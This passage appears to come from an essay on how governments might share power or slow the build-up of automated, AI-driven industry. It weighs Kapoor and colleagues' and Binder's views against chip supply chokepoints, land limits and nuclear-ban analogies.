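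Agreeing to share power while the outcome is uncertain seems sensible, and it would be worth doing even if full automation were decades away. Holding countries to the agreement is harder, because a country that broke its promise would need to face some penalty even after its output had grown several times larger than everyone else's.

### Whether governments could slow the build-up

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited mainly by people and organisations. They point out that AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. If they are right, governments would have more time than in Binder's model, and people would keep some leverage for as long as organisations needed them.

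Kapoor and colleagues also show that societies can resist a technology that already works. Self-driving cars have met opposition despite being safer than human drivers, and some places ban legal advice from AI. Kapoor and colleagues think slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake and want institutions to reform. Their examples may not apply to heavy industry, though, because a robot mine in a desert has few neighbours to object, unlike a robot taxi that shares the road with voters.

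Binder agrees that regulation would slow the build-up but doubts that it could stop it. If one American state banned robot factories, investors would build them next door. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would end up with far more industry. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology. Binder concludes that someone would adopt it, because the temptation would never go away.

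A country willing to host an automated economy would also need the equipment and space to build it. Binder writes that such an economy could be built almost anywhere, but its advanced chips would depend on ASML and TSMC. A few governments acting together could therefore withhold essential equipment, at least until another country learned to make it. Small countries would also run short of space. Binder expects solar panels to supply 40 watts per square metre, so covering 10,000 square kilometres, an area a little smaller than Qatar, would supply 400 gigawatts. That would support a very large industry, but it is only about 2 percent of the power the world uses now. Growing much beyond that would require imported fuel, nuclear reactors or more land.

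*The realpolitik AI*, a personal blog post, cites nuclear energy as proof that countries can give up large benefits for security. The post doubts that this would work for AI, because nuclear technology needs uranium from a few good mines, while chips are made from sand. But the scarce input for chips is the machines that make them, which are at least as concentrated as uranium mines, so inspectors would have something to track. A ban on automated industry would also have to separate permitted uses of these machines from forbidden ones, which is harder because they also make chips for phones, cars and hospitals.

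Binder's argument is strongest against a permanent worldwide ban. It is much weaker against a delay of five or ten years, because only the countries that control the main supplies would have to cooperate, and only for that long. Even a few years could be enough to pass a tax law or negotiate a treaty.

Some of the preparations could also conflict. Spreading chip factories across more democracies, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, would make it harder for one country or company to dominate, but more governments would have to agree before anyone could slow the build-up.
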